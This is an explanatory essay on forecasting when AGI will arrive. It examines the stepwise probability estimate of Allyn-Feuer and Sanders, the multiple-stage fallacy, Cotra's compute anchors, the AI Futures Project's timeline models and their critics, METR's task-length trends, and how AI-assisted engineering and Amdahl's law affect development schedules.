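The 24% is not quite a forecast of a first demonstration, because somebody would still have to afford the computer, and a war or a ban could cause delays. If all five disruptions applied in full, the 24% would fall to 9%. But some should matter less for a first demonstration, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation and war to become more likely partly because AGI has already appeared.

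Readers who quote the 0.4% as the chance of AGI therefore misreport it. DeepMind defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which does not require robots, a price of $25 an hour or 500 million artificial workers. Sanders told commenters that he would have given a higher probability for AI as smart as humans, and that he expected AI to become "wildly more powerful". Most of the ten steps concern deployment, which comes after a working system is built and so falls outside execution risk.

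The high bar also makes the estimate hard to raise. If the software were certain to work and nothing disrupted progress, the three steps on cost, robots and supply would still give a probability of only 4.4%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics replied that almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains the objection. Its main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

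By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver had given him a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, which implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets put it at 75%. Trump went on to win. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, but he faults the implied 25%. A candidate who has already survived four supposedly even contests is probably much stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities from the start.

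The criticism is that forecasters make three mistakes. First, they don't fully imagine the world in which the earlier steps have succeeded, even when they know they should. Second, they avoid high probabilities, perhaps because they have read about overconfidence. Someone who never assigns a step more than 80% will give ten steps at most an 11% chance, however likely the outcome is. Third, they overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in the fifth stage that he didn't need the sixth, a fight at the convention.

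Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method, which goes further than his example supports. Steven Byrnes jokingly described a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule of probability, which is a theorem, is false. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky has identified two real mistakes, treating optional steps as required and failing to condition properly, but that people often remember the fallacy's name without finding the mistake in the argument.

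Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He also said that he had wanted a favourable answer and would have signed up if he had got one. He admitted that an early version of the calculation had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to 75%, and he agreed that it is hard to react to an imagined success as strongly as to a real one.

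Kaufman then asked whether the method usually helps or hurts, and pointed out that two examples cannot settle this. His own example in its favour was the conversion funnel, which estimates how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each stage. Funnels work fairly well, but a company can measure what share of the visitors who reached the third stage went on to the fourth, so its figures are automatically conditional on reaching the earlier stage. AGI forecasters have no such data and must estimate how likely it is that there will be enough robots, given cheap AGI.

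### Did Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make these mistakes?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this charge and discussed Silver's error themselves. They say their steps are broad enough to cover many routes, and that their conditional probabilities differ from their unconditional ones. For example, they assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's, but also face more regulation and a higher risk of war. When commenters objected, Sanders repeated this and asked them to supply their own numbers.

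The step on chips and power still does not seem fully conditional on meeting the $25 limit. It includes a case that needs a billion wafers. At the paper's figures of 50 chips per wafer and $2.50 per chip-hour, running that many chips would cost about $1,100 for each hour of work the AGIs did. The limit covers training as well as running, so this case cannot occur if the limit has been met. Removing the three of the seven cases that would break the limit raises the average chance of success from 46% to 79%, and the final answer from 0.4% to 0.7%.

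One commenter raised a similar objection to the estimate's treatment of war. A conflict over Taiwan matters so much because most advanced chips are made there, but if chip production had expanded massively, there would probably be factories in many places. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might be too pessimistic.

The same commenter pointed out that the list includes disasters that could slow progress but no surprises that could speed it up. They suggested three, each with a 5% chance of putting the world back on schedule: an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Including these raises the estimate to about 14%. The 5% is made up, and the commenter conceded that it would be harder to put a world decades behind back on schedule than to delay one slightly ahead. But even a 1% chance for each would raise the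 estimate to more than 3%. Sanders agreed that adding such surprises was reasonable.

If the first five steps all succeed by 2043, they will probably do so shortly before then, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to interfere. Sanders explained that he meant disruptions that come earlier, in a world that would otherwise have succeeded. That makes it valid to multiply the probabilities, but then it is wrong to raise the risk of war because AGI already exists, unless an expensive AGI comes many years before the cheap one.

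### Christiano's objections

In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that several of the steps were not necessary. In his view, a shortage of chips, AI that learns slowly or a war over Taiwan would each make AGI harder to build by 2043, but not impossible, and progress on one step could make up for setbacks on another. For example, developers with much better algorithms would need fewer chips.

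He compared the method to estimating whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. If each quantity varies symmetrically around its own average, the sum has a 50% chance of being above average. Requiring all five to be above average gives $0.5^5$, or about 3%. Using conditional probabilities does not solve this problem, because the mistake is requiring every quantity to be above average. Sanders replied that the estimates already allowed for wars and depressions that do not cause a fatal delay. His reply answers the point about disruptions better than the one about algorithms and chips, which the essay combines when estimating running costs but then separates again.

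Christiano said that reinforcement learning already ran on many copies in parallel, and that the essay gave no good reason why this would stop working. He estimated that existing methods might need 10,000 successive rounds of practice, with thousands of copies practising in each round. For a task that takes an hour, that is about 14 months. Sanders replied that the difficulty was getting feedback from the real world. He said that self-driving companies had simulated enormous distances and still needed fleets of real cars, and he found it hard to imagine thousands of copies learning to teach swimming by practising on children.

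Christiano was most sceptical of the brain estimate. If a brain does $10^{20}$ operations a second and driving takes even 1% of that, a self-driving car should need about $10^{18}$. He estimated that existing cars used about $10^{14}$. Sanders called the argument excellent but was reluctant to change the estimate much, because those cars still handled snow, new routes and unusual situations much worse than people do.

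In the formula for running costs, each tenfold cut in the brain estimate adds about ten percentage points to the 16%, which agrees with what Sanders told commenters. With $10^{15}$ operations a second, the figure Byrnes used for his training estimate, the step's probability rises to about 66%, but the final probability is still only 1.6%.

Reaching the judges' range takes several changes together. With 66% for running costs and 79% for chips and power, the estimate is 2.8%. It rises to 7% if fast learning is also certain, and to 12% if robots are unnecessary too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that you have to disagree with them about a lot to get above 10%. But those disagreements may well be correlated, since someone who thinks Allyn-Feuer and Sanders underestimate software has a reason to raise the probabilities of all of the first three steps.

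### The steps in December 2026

In the three and a half years since the essay, the clearest change has been in the price of using AI. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of output. In August 2025 it charged $2 for the same amount from GPT-5 mini, a stronger model. At that price, $25 buys 12.5 million tokens, or about 3,500 per second for an hour. The cost of text was hardly an obstacle even in 2023. But nobody knows how much computing a system would need to do a person's whole job, and newer models use far more tokens because they reason at length.

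The overall trend is also faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. They expected computing per dollar to improve about 38-fold in 15 years, or 27% a year. The DeepMind report estimates about 50% a year, and when its figure for better algorithms is included, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. At that rate, the 100,000-fold improvement called for in the essay would take just under eight years. This is encouraging for the third step, but the gains from algorithms apply to training models to a level already reached, and may not carry over to running an AGI.

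Learning from many copies in parallel is now routine for work that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs. Christiano was right about these tasks, but Sanders's concern remains for work where feedback is slow, expensive or dangerous.

Chip supply has grown faster than in the essay's optimistic case. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $16 billion a year in early 2023, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called its recent growth of 50% a year "blistering". In the quarter to October 2025, data-center revenue was $51.2 billion, or about $205 billion a year. Growth of 50% a year would have brought it to less than $50 billion a year. Some of the difference comes from higher prices and sales of networking equipment, so revenue overstates the growth in chip supply.

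Developers have still run short of chips and power. The essay considers electricity needs as high as the output of thousands of large power plants. At the essay's figure of 2 kilowatts per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs uses a fifth of one such plant's output.

Robots have become cheaper but are not nearly capable enough. By the essay's calculation, a robot body could cost about $200,000 if it lasted 20,000 hours. In 2024 the Chinese company Unitree offered a small humanoid for $16,000, but it could not do most manual jobs. In late 2026 humanoids were still mostly in demonstrations and factory trials. To do the physical part of a tenth of the world's work, manufacturers would have to make around 40 million a year, far more than they make now. Driverless taxis have done better, and Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities. That weakens the essay's use of self-driving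 as an example of failure, though the service spread slowly, as Sanders had predicted.

It is too early to judge the essay's forecast about regulation. By late 2026 the American government had delayed particular models for weeks but had not stopped laboratories from training new ones. The essay predicted that pressure for regulation would grow as AI became more capable, and a serious restriction could still come at any time in the next 16 years.

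The other disruptions are similar. In July 2021, one group of forecasters quoted in the essay gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. No such conflict happened in that time. An event with a 14% chance usually doesn't happen, so its absence is only weak evidence about the years up to 2043.

The algorithms step depends on whether the design for AGI is nearly complete or still missing something basic, which people dispute. AI has achieved much more since 2023 than the essay's examples suggested it soon would, so 60% now looks low to me for the next 16 years, but no test can settle the question before somebody builds the system.

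### Testing an argument of this kind

The first check is whether each step is necessary, meaning that the outcome could not happen if the step failed. Most of the ten steps are not necessary for a first demonstration of AGI. A step that isn't necessary should change the estimated probability of success or the date, but the whole estimate should not be multiplied by that step's probability.

The steps near the end of the list can be used to test whether the probabilities are really conditional. If AGI already exists, costs less than $25 an hour and has plenty of robots and chips, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for the remaining steps imply only a 38% chance that it gets past the disruptions. Anyone who finds that too low would need to raise those estimates before multiplying, as Silver should have done with the last two stages.

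Other routes are harder to check because a forecaster cannot list the ones nobody has thought of. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders unintentionally show how much the list matters. In an appendix, they describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which would suggest a starting estimate of 9% for transformative AGI. They admit that someone who listed two failures and 20 successes could get 91% the same way.

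Another check is whether the method would have predicted past successes. If somebody in 2018 had named eight things that had to go right for language models to pass PhD-level exams by 2025, and had given each a 60% chance, multiplying them would have given 1.7%, yet the models passed. But the method would also have correctly given low odds to companies' promises of self-driving cars by 2020. A fair test would need many old questions, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a comparison with forecasts made without splitting the outcome into steps. Kaufman asked readers for examples in 2016, and seven years later he still had only a handful. Sanders has done well in forecasting tournaments, but most of the technology questions he answered there covered months or a few years, not twenty.

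## How do AGI forecasting models allow for engineering delay?

Most forecasting models do not multiply a list of conditions, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. They take something measurable, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI can do, and work out when it will reach the level a milestone requires:

$$\text{date} = \text{today} + \frac{\text{distance left}}{\text{speed of progress}} + \text{lag}$$

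Forecasters can model engineering difficulty as a longer distance to AGI, slower progress or a separate lag. Adding a year of lag always moves the forecast date by a year, but adding the distance covered in a year at the current pace may move it by much less if the forecaster expects progress to speed up.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020's algorithms. The lowest anchor was one human upbringing, about $10^{24}$ operations, and the highest was the whole of evolution, about $10^{41}$. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, the price of computing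 would halve about every two and a half years, and budgets would double every two years. Her median date was 2050.

Cotra added no lag for engineering and assumed the system would arrive in the year the computation became affordable. She expected this to slightly overstate the chance of arrival by early dates, since data, engineering and testing also take time, and to understate the chance of arrival by later dates, since somebody might find a cheaper route.

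A simplified calculation shows that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast more than an allowance for engineering delay. Suppose the training run needs ten billion times as much computation as a developer could afford in 2020. At Cotra's rates, chips improve 1.32-fold a year, budgets grow 1.41-fold and algorithms improve 1.32-fold, which together give 2.46-fold growth a year. Reaching ten billion then takes a little over 25 years, and a three-year lag for engineering would add three more. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same increase takes about 13 years.

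Algorithmic progress turned out to be the main error, while most of the other inputs were about right. Cotra had only one relevant study, which measured progress in image recognition, and she assumed slower progress than it found. By 2022 she had moved her own median forecast to 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than new events.

Later models kept her approach and added the effect of AI speeding up research. One of these, Davidson's, originally gave a date of 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with current figures. In these models, misjudging the speed of progress has mattered far more than leaving out engineering delay.

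### Benchmarks and gaps

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, 2025). A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

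Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They estimated when AI would match the best human on five of these tasks, which people had worked on for up to eight hours, and called that point saturation. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

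| Gap | What the system must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects, with tests provided | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
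| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many copies, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown problems | Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

This is close to an item-by-item forecast of execution risk. Much of that risk is integration risk, since a system that can finish an isolated task still has to work inside a large codebase that other people keep changing. The ranges are very wide. Lifland's 80% range for missing feedback runs from less than a month to nearly four years, and his range for unknown problems runs from one to 30 months.

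FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* accepted the same list of steps but expected some of them to take much longer, partly because AI agents rely heavily on automatic scoring, which most real projects lack. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

The months in the table are not calendar months, because Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up its own development as the gaps closed. In their April model, half of all progress came from algorithms and half from computing power. If $m$ is the speedup in algorithms, overall progress runs at $(1+m)/2$ times the 2024 rate. Lifland's medians have $m$ rising exponentially from about 1.17 at saturation to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The 42.5 months of progress therefore take

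$$\int_0^{42.5} \frac{2\,dp}{1+m(p)} \approx 22\ \text{months}$$

where $p$ is the progress made so far. Lifland's median for saturation was early 2027, and 22 months later is late 2028. His full simulation, which drew each input at random thousands of times, gave a median of December 2028.

The assumed speedup also shrinks any engineering delay. By the same calculation, an extra 12 months of gaps moves the date back by only about six months. Switching off the speedup in the full simulation moves the median four years later, partly because long delays then extend into an investment slowdown that starts in 2029 in the model. Lifland gave 2030 as his overall forecast to allow for mistakes in the model.

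### titotal's criticism

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a computational physicist who went through the code argues that the data in the benchmark step hardly matter. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores after assuming that scores would level off well above the best human's. When titotal fitted the curve without that assumption, it levelled off almost at once and never reached saturation. In any case, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement, not the fitted curve.

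The main objection from titotal was that the gaps are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so nobody can check them. At least one gap was also inconsistent with the rest of the model. Lifland had based the three months for engineering complexity on task lengths doubling every three months, but in many of the simulations they would be doubling much faster by then. Correcting this would shorten the gap, but the gap is only three months, so the final date would hardly change.

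A more damaging criticism concerned the simpler model in the same supplement, which extrapolated the length of tasks that AI could complete. It started from 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. In 40–45% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings then has a ceiling:

$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + \cdots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45\ \text{months}$$

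However hard the target is, AI reaches it within 45 months. The table gives the wait for three possible targets, before any speedup from AI doing research:

| Task length needed for a superhuman coder | Steady doubling | Doublings that get 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years of work | 104 months | 41 months |

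Lifland's median estimate of the required time horizon was ten years, and his 80% range went up to 1,200 years. He set the requirement that high mainly to allow for the differences between METR's tidy tasks and real engineering. Raising it from ten years to 1,200 adds 31 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only four months if the doublings accelerate. Assuming acceleration therefore removes most of the delay that the allowance for engineering difficulty would otherwise add.

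Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that titotal had found real mistakes, and paid a $500 bounty for them. They defended using judgement where there were no data, and thought it reasonable to assume a high ceiling for RE-Bench because existing solutions already scored far above the level where titotal's curve flattened. They considered their model the least bad available. That may be true, but it could still be a poor guide to whether a gap will take six months or four years. The useful part of the exercise is the list of expected delays, because others can substitute their own numbers.

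The list may also be incomplete. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, objected that people are bad at guessing what a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. For example, some researchers once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. The allowance for unknown problems is meant to cover such gaps, but Lifland's 5.5 months looks short given that history.

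### The December 2025 model

In a May 2025 revision, Lifland took better account of diminishing returns in software research and made other changes, which moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The December 2025 model replaced both earlier models. In it, the forecaster chooses a task length at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder. That one number replaces the list of gaps and has to account for everything METR's tasks leave out. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a month would be enough or a hundred years would be needed.

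With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the older task-length model to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Later by |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |
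| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about task length | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from slower projected progress rather than a harder target. The old model assumed that each improvement was as easy to find as the last, and a bug exaggerated the help from early AI systems. The model also left out experiments. Even if an AI writes code ten times as fast, there are no more chips to test the code on, so experiments still have to wait.

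These corrections changed the forecast more than the new evidence since April had. Lifland then used his judgement to move his forecast for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Kokotajlo kept his median the same and widened the range on both sides. He also tried his settings with steady doubling instead of accelerating doubling, which moved the date for the automated coder back five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024 returned it to 2030.

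### The forecasts of 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured average delay directly by comparing their scenario with actual events. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening in 2027 as their scenario predicted. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

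By August the group preferred a different measure, how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimates that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. Raising the required speedup from 20 to 32 times would add less than four months, while lengthening each doubling from five months to seven would add more than eight.

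The August version also added the time needed to train a model with a newly discovered algorithm. Earlier versions had let an AI benefit from a better algorithm as soon as it discovered it, so the change makes very sudden jumps in ability less likely. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thought there might be other steps like this that nobody had noticed, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

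On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They shortened their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by much more than their model had predicted.

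Six methods gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
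| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Several of the methods rely on data from the same company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods also have no separate term for engineering delay, so they leave out any obstacle that has not yet slowed Anthropic down. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, based on tests in September, that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. That is compatible with success in 2027, but it leaves little time for setbacks.

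Over 20 months, the same group moved its dates several years later, mostly because it modelled research more carefully, and then several years earlier, largely because of one report. Anyone using these forecasts should allow for an error of at least that size in either direction.

### Extrapolating task length

The simplest forecasts don't divide AI progress into components. METR measures how long people take to complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length had been doubling every four months. In its November update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

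With a four-month doubling time, a target $k$ times as long takes a further

$$4\log_2 k\ \text{months}$$

If replacing a researcher requires tasks ten times as long as a forecaster assumed, the forecast date becomes 13 months later. Requiring greater reliability also delays it. In METR's 2025 data, requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% cut the length of tasks AI could complete to about a fifth, which amounts to a delay of nine months.

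The trend is best established for work that a computer can check. For the update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's account of the update, also warns that progress is becoming harder to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

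Forecasters can treat engineering delay as a lag. Jurkovic compared messy tasks with tidy ones in METR's 2025 data and found that models were 7 to 15 months behind on the messy ones. If the lag stays about that long, extrapolating from tidy tasks gives a date for AGI that is around a year too early. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, the lag will keep growing and no fixed correction will be enough.

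### Counting the same failures twice

Pushing an extrapolated date later to allow for failed training runs is usually a mistake, because the trend already reflects such failures. While task lengths were doubling every four months, developers were also losing weeks to crashes, abandoning designs and training models that disappointed them.

A forecast based on past progress already allows for failed projects if the failure rate stays the same. For example, if a milestone is nine doublings away and the frontier gains three doublings a year, the forecast is three years. A forecaster who believes that a third of large projects fail might cut the rate to two doublings a year, which gives four and a half years. But if a third of projects were failing all along, this counts the failures twice, because the three doublings a year came from the two-thirds that worked.

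A further discount makes sense only if projects are about to fail more often, and it should cover only the increase in failures. If every project had worked, the frontier would have gained 4.5 doublings a year. With a third of projects failing, it gained 3. If the share that fails rises to half, it would gain 2.25, and the milestone would take four years instead of three. The right correction would then be one year rather than eighteen months.

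Some conditions are probably new. Clusters of 100,000 chips fail more often than the smaller ones that produced most of the trend, and nobody has much experience of training models on tasks that take months to score. A shortage of power or chips would also slow everyone at once. Kokotajlo pointed out in December 2025 that the trend had steepened when companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and that they could not keep increasing this spending as quickly once it made up most of their training spending. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR's update suggests that the slowdown had not begun by November 2026, at least for tasks a computer can check.

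The trend also says little about any particular project. Imagine three developers that each release a model once a year, four months apart, each on trend at its release:

| Month | Task length on trend | What happens | Best model available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | A releases | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | B's training run fails | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | C releases | 4 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | A releases | 8 hours |
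| 16 | 16 hours | B releases, a year late | 16 hours |

Developer B loses a year, but the frontier is behind schedule for only four months and then catches up completely. By month 16 a two-hour model would be far behind the frontier, so B has to build a better model instead of finishing its old one.

Something similar happened during OpenAI's long gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, when METR's trend became steeper because OpenAI and its rivals were getting large gains from reinforcement learning instead. A forecaster who judged the whole field by what happened to GPT-4.5 would have been badly wrong.

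The result in the table holds only because C's progress does not depend on B's. If all three had relied on the same late shipment of chips, the frontier would have slipped by as much as B did.

### Definition or delay?

Forecasts of AGI still differ by decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can.

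Legg's less demanding definition of AGI probably explains part of his earlier date. Definitions explain less of the difference between the panel and the AI Futures Project. The project's standard of beating top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, higher than the panel's standard of beating the 90th percentile, yet the project expects AI to meet it about twenty years sooner.

The panel's question is about "every" occupation, while the AI Futures Project says "virtually all" tasks, and this difference in wording does matter. Suppose there are 100 occupations and AI masters each after a random wait, independent of the others and exponentially distributed with an average of one year. On average, AI masters 95 of them after 2.9 years and all 100 after 5.2 years, about 1.8 times as long.

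Under these invented assumptions, someone who expects 95% of occupations within two years would expect the full set less than two years later. For the panel, whose median expert expects to wait 24 years for all occupations, 95% would be about 13 years away, around 2039. Wording would then account for about half of the difference and expected delay for the rest. The share due to wording is probably smaller in reality, because a better model tends to help in many occupations at once.

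Engineering delay is hard to isolate in survey forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines that outperform people at every possible task was 2047, but for the full automation of all occupations it was 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people understood the questions, not from a technical step between the two milestones.

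The effect of engineering delay is clearest when forecasters define the milestone the same way. In April 2025, Lifland and FutureSearch both forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, using the same estimate of when RE-Bench would be saturated. Lifland's model gave a median of 2028 and FutureSearch's gave 2032. Most of the four-year difference came from their estimates of how long it would take to turn a system that does well on tests into one that can do the job.

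## Do automated engineering and safety pauses change the schedule?

Lifland and FutureSearch disagreed about how long the engineering would take, and AI systems now do some of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and that four years earlier it could hardly write a coherent line. If AI speeds up the rest of the work too, sound designs should become working systems sooner. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also held back training for safety and security reasons, which delays those systems.

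AI helps most with the requirements of a large training run that depend on software. It can write the code that splits a model across chips, look for the bug when a job crashes, set up and run small experiments, and tune the low-level programs that control the chips. Tuning suits AI because a computer can time and score each attempt immediately. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and a computer keeps the ones that score best. It made one important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Fudan University describes a later result from Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview model achieved a 52-fold speedup on a test of code optimisation. The size of such a speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was.

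AI could also help diagnose failed runs. When Argonne's job stalled, for example, an AI agent could have searched the logs before any machine was replaced on a guess. There is much less public evidence on this work, and it is harder to score because a team may not know for weeks whether it has found the real cause.

### How much faster does AI make people?

METR ran the best-known controlled trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task, so they couldn't save it for the tasks where it would help most. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

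The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who already knew their code extremely well, so it provides little evidence of what AI can do now. Its more lasting lesson is that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using its Claude models in about 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive.

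METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI, and these were probably tasks where AI would have saved a lot of time.

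METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts in November. The estimate concerned the progress of a whole company, while the trials timed individual tasks. METR had no control group, so it had to judge how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI. The estimate is more relevant to AGI than the trials but much less rigorous. It doesn't contradict them, because the models of October 2026 were far better than those of early 2025.

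Amodei (2026) also thinks the speedup is large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He can see evidence that outsiders can't. But his essay argues for slowing down, and the effect of AI's own work is hard to separate from that of more chips and staff.

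### Amdahl's law

AI can write most of a project's code without making the project much faster. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of an engineer's week, and AI does 90% of that writing instantly. The engineer saves 18% of the week. The other four-fifths, which might go on meetings, planning experiments and waiting for results, take as long as before.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, about computers that divide a job among several processors. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

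$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 60 weeks of work in a 100-week project ten times as fast, that work takes 6 weeks. The other 40 weeks, which include full-scale training runs and building a data center, don't change. The project now takes 46 weeks, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 40 weeks, which is only 2.5 times as fast.

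| Share of the work AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

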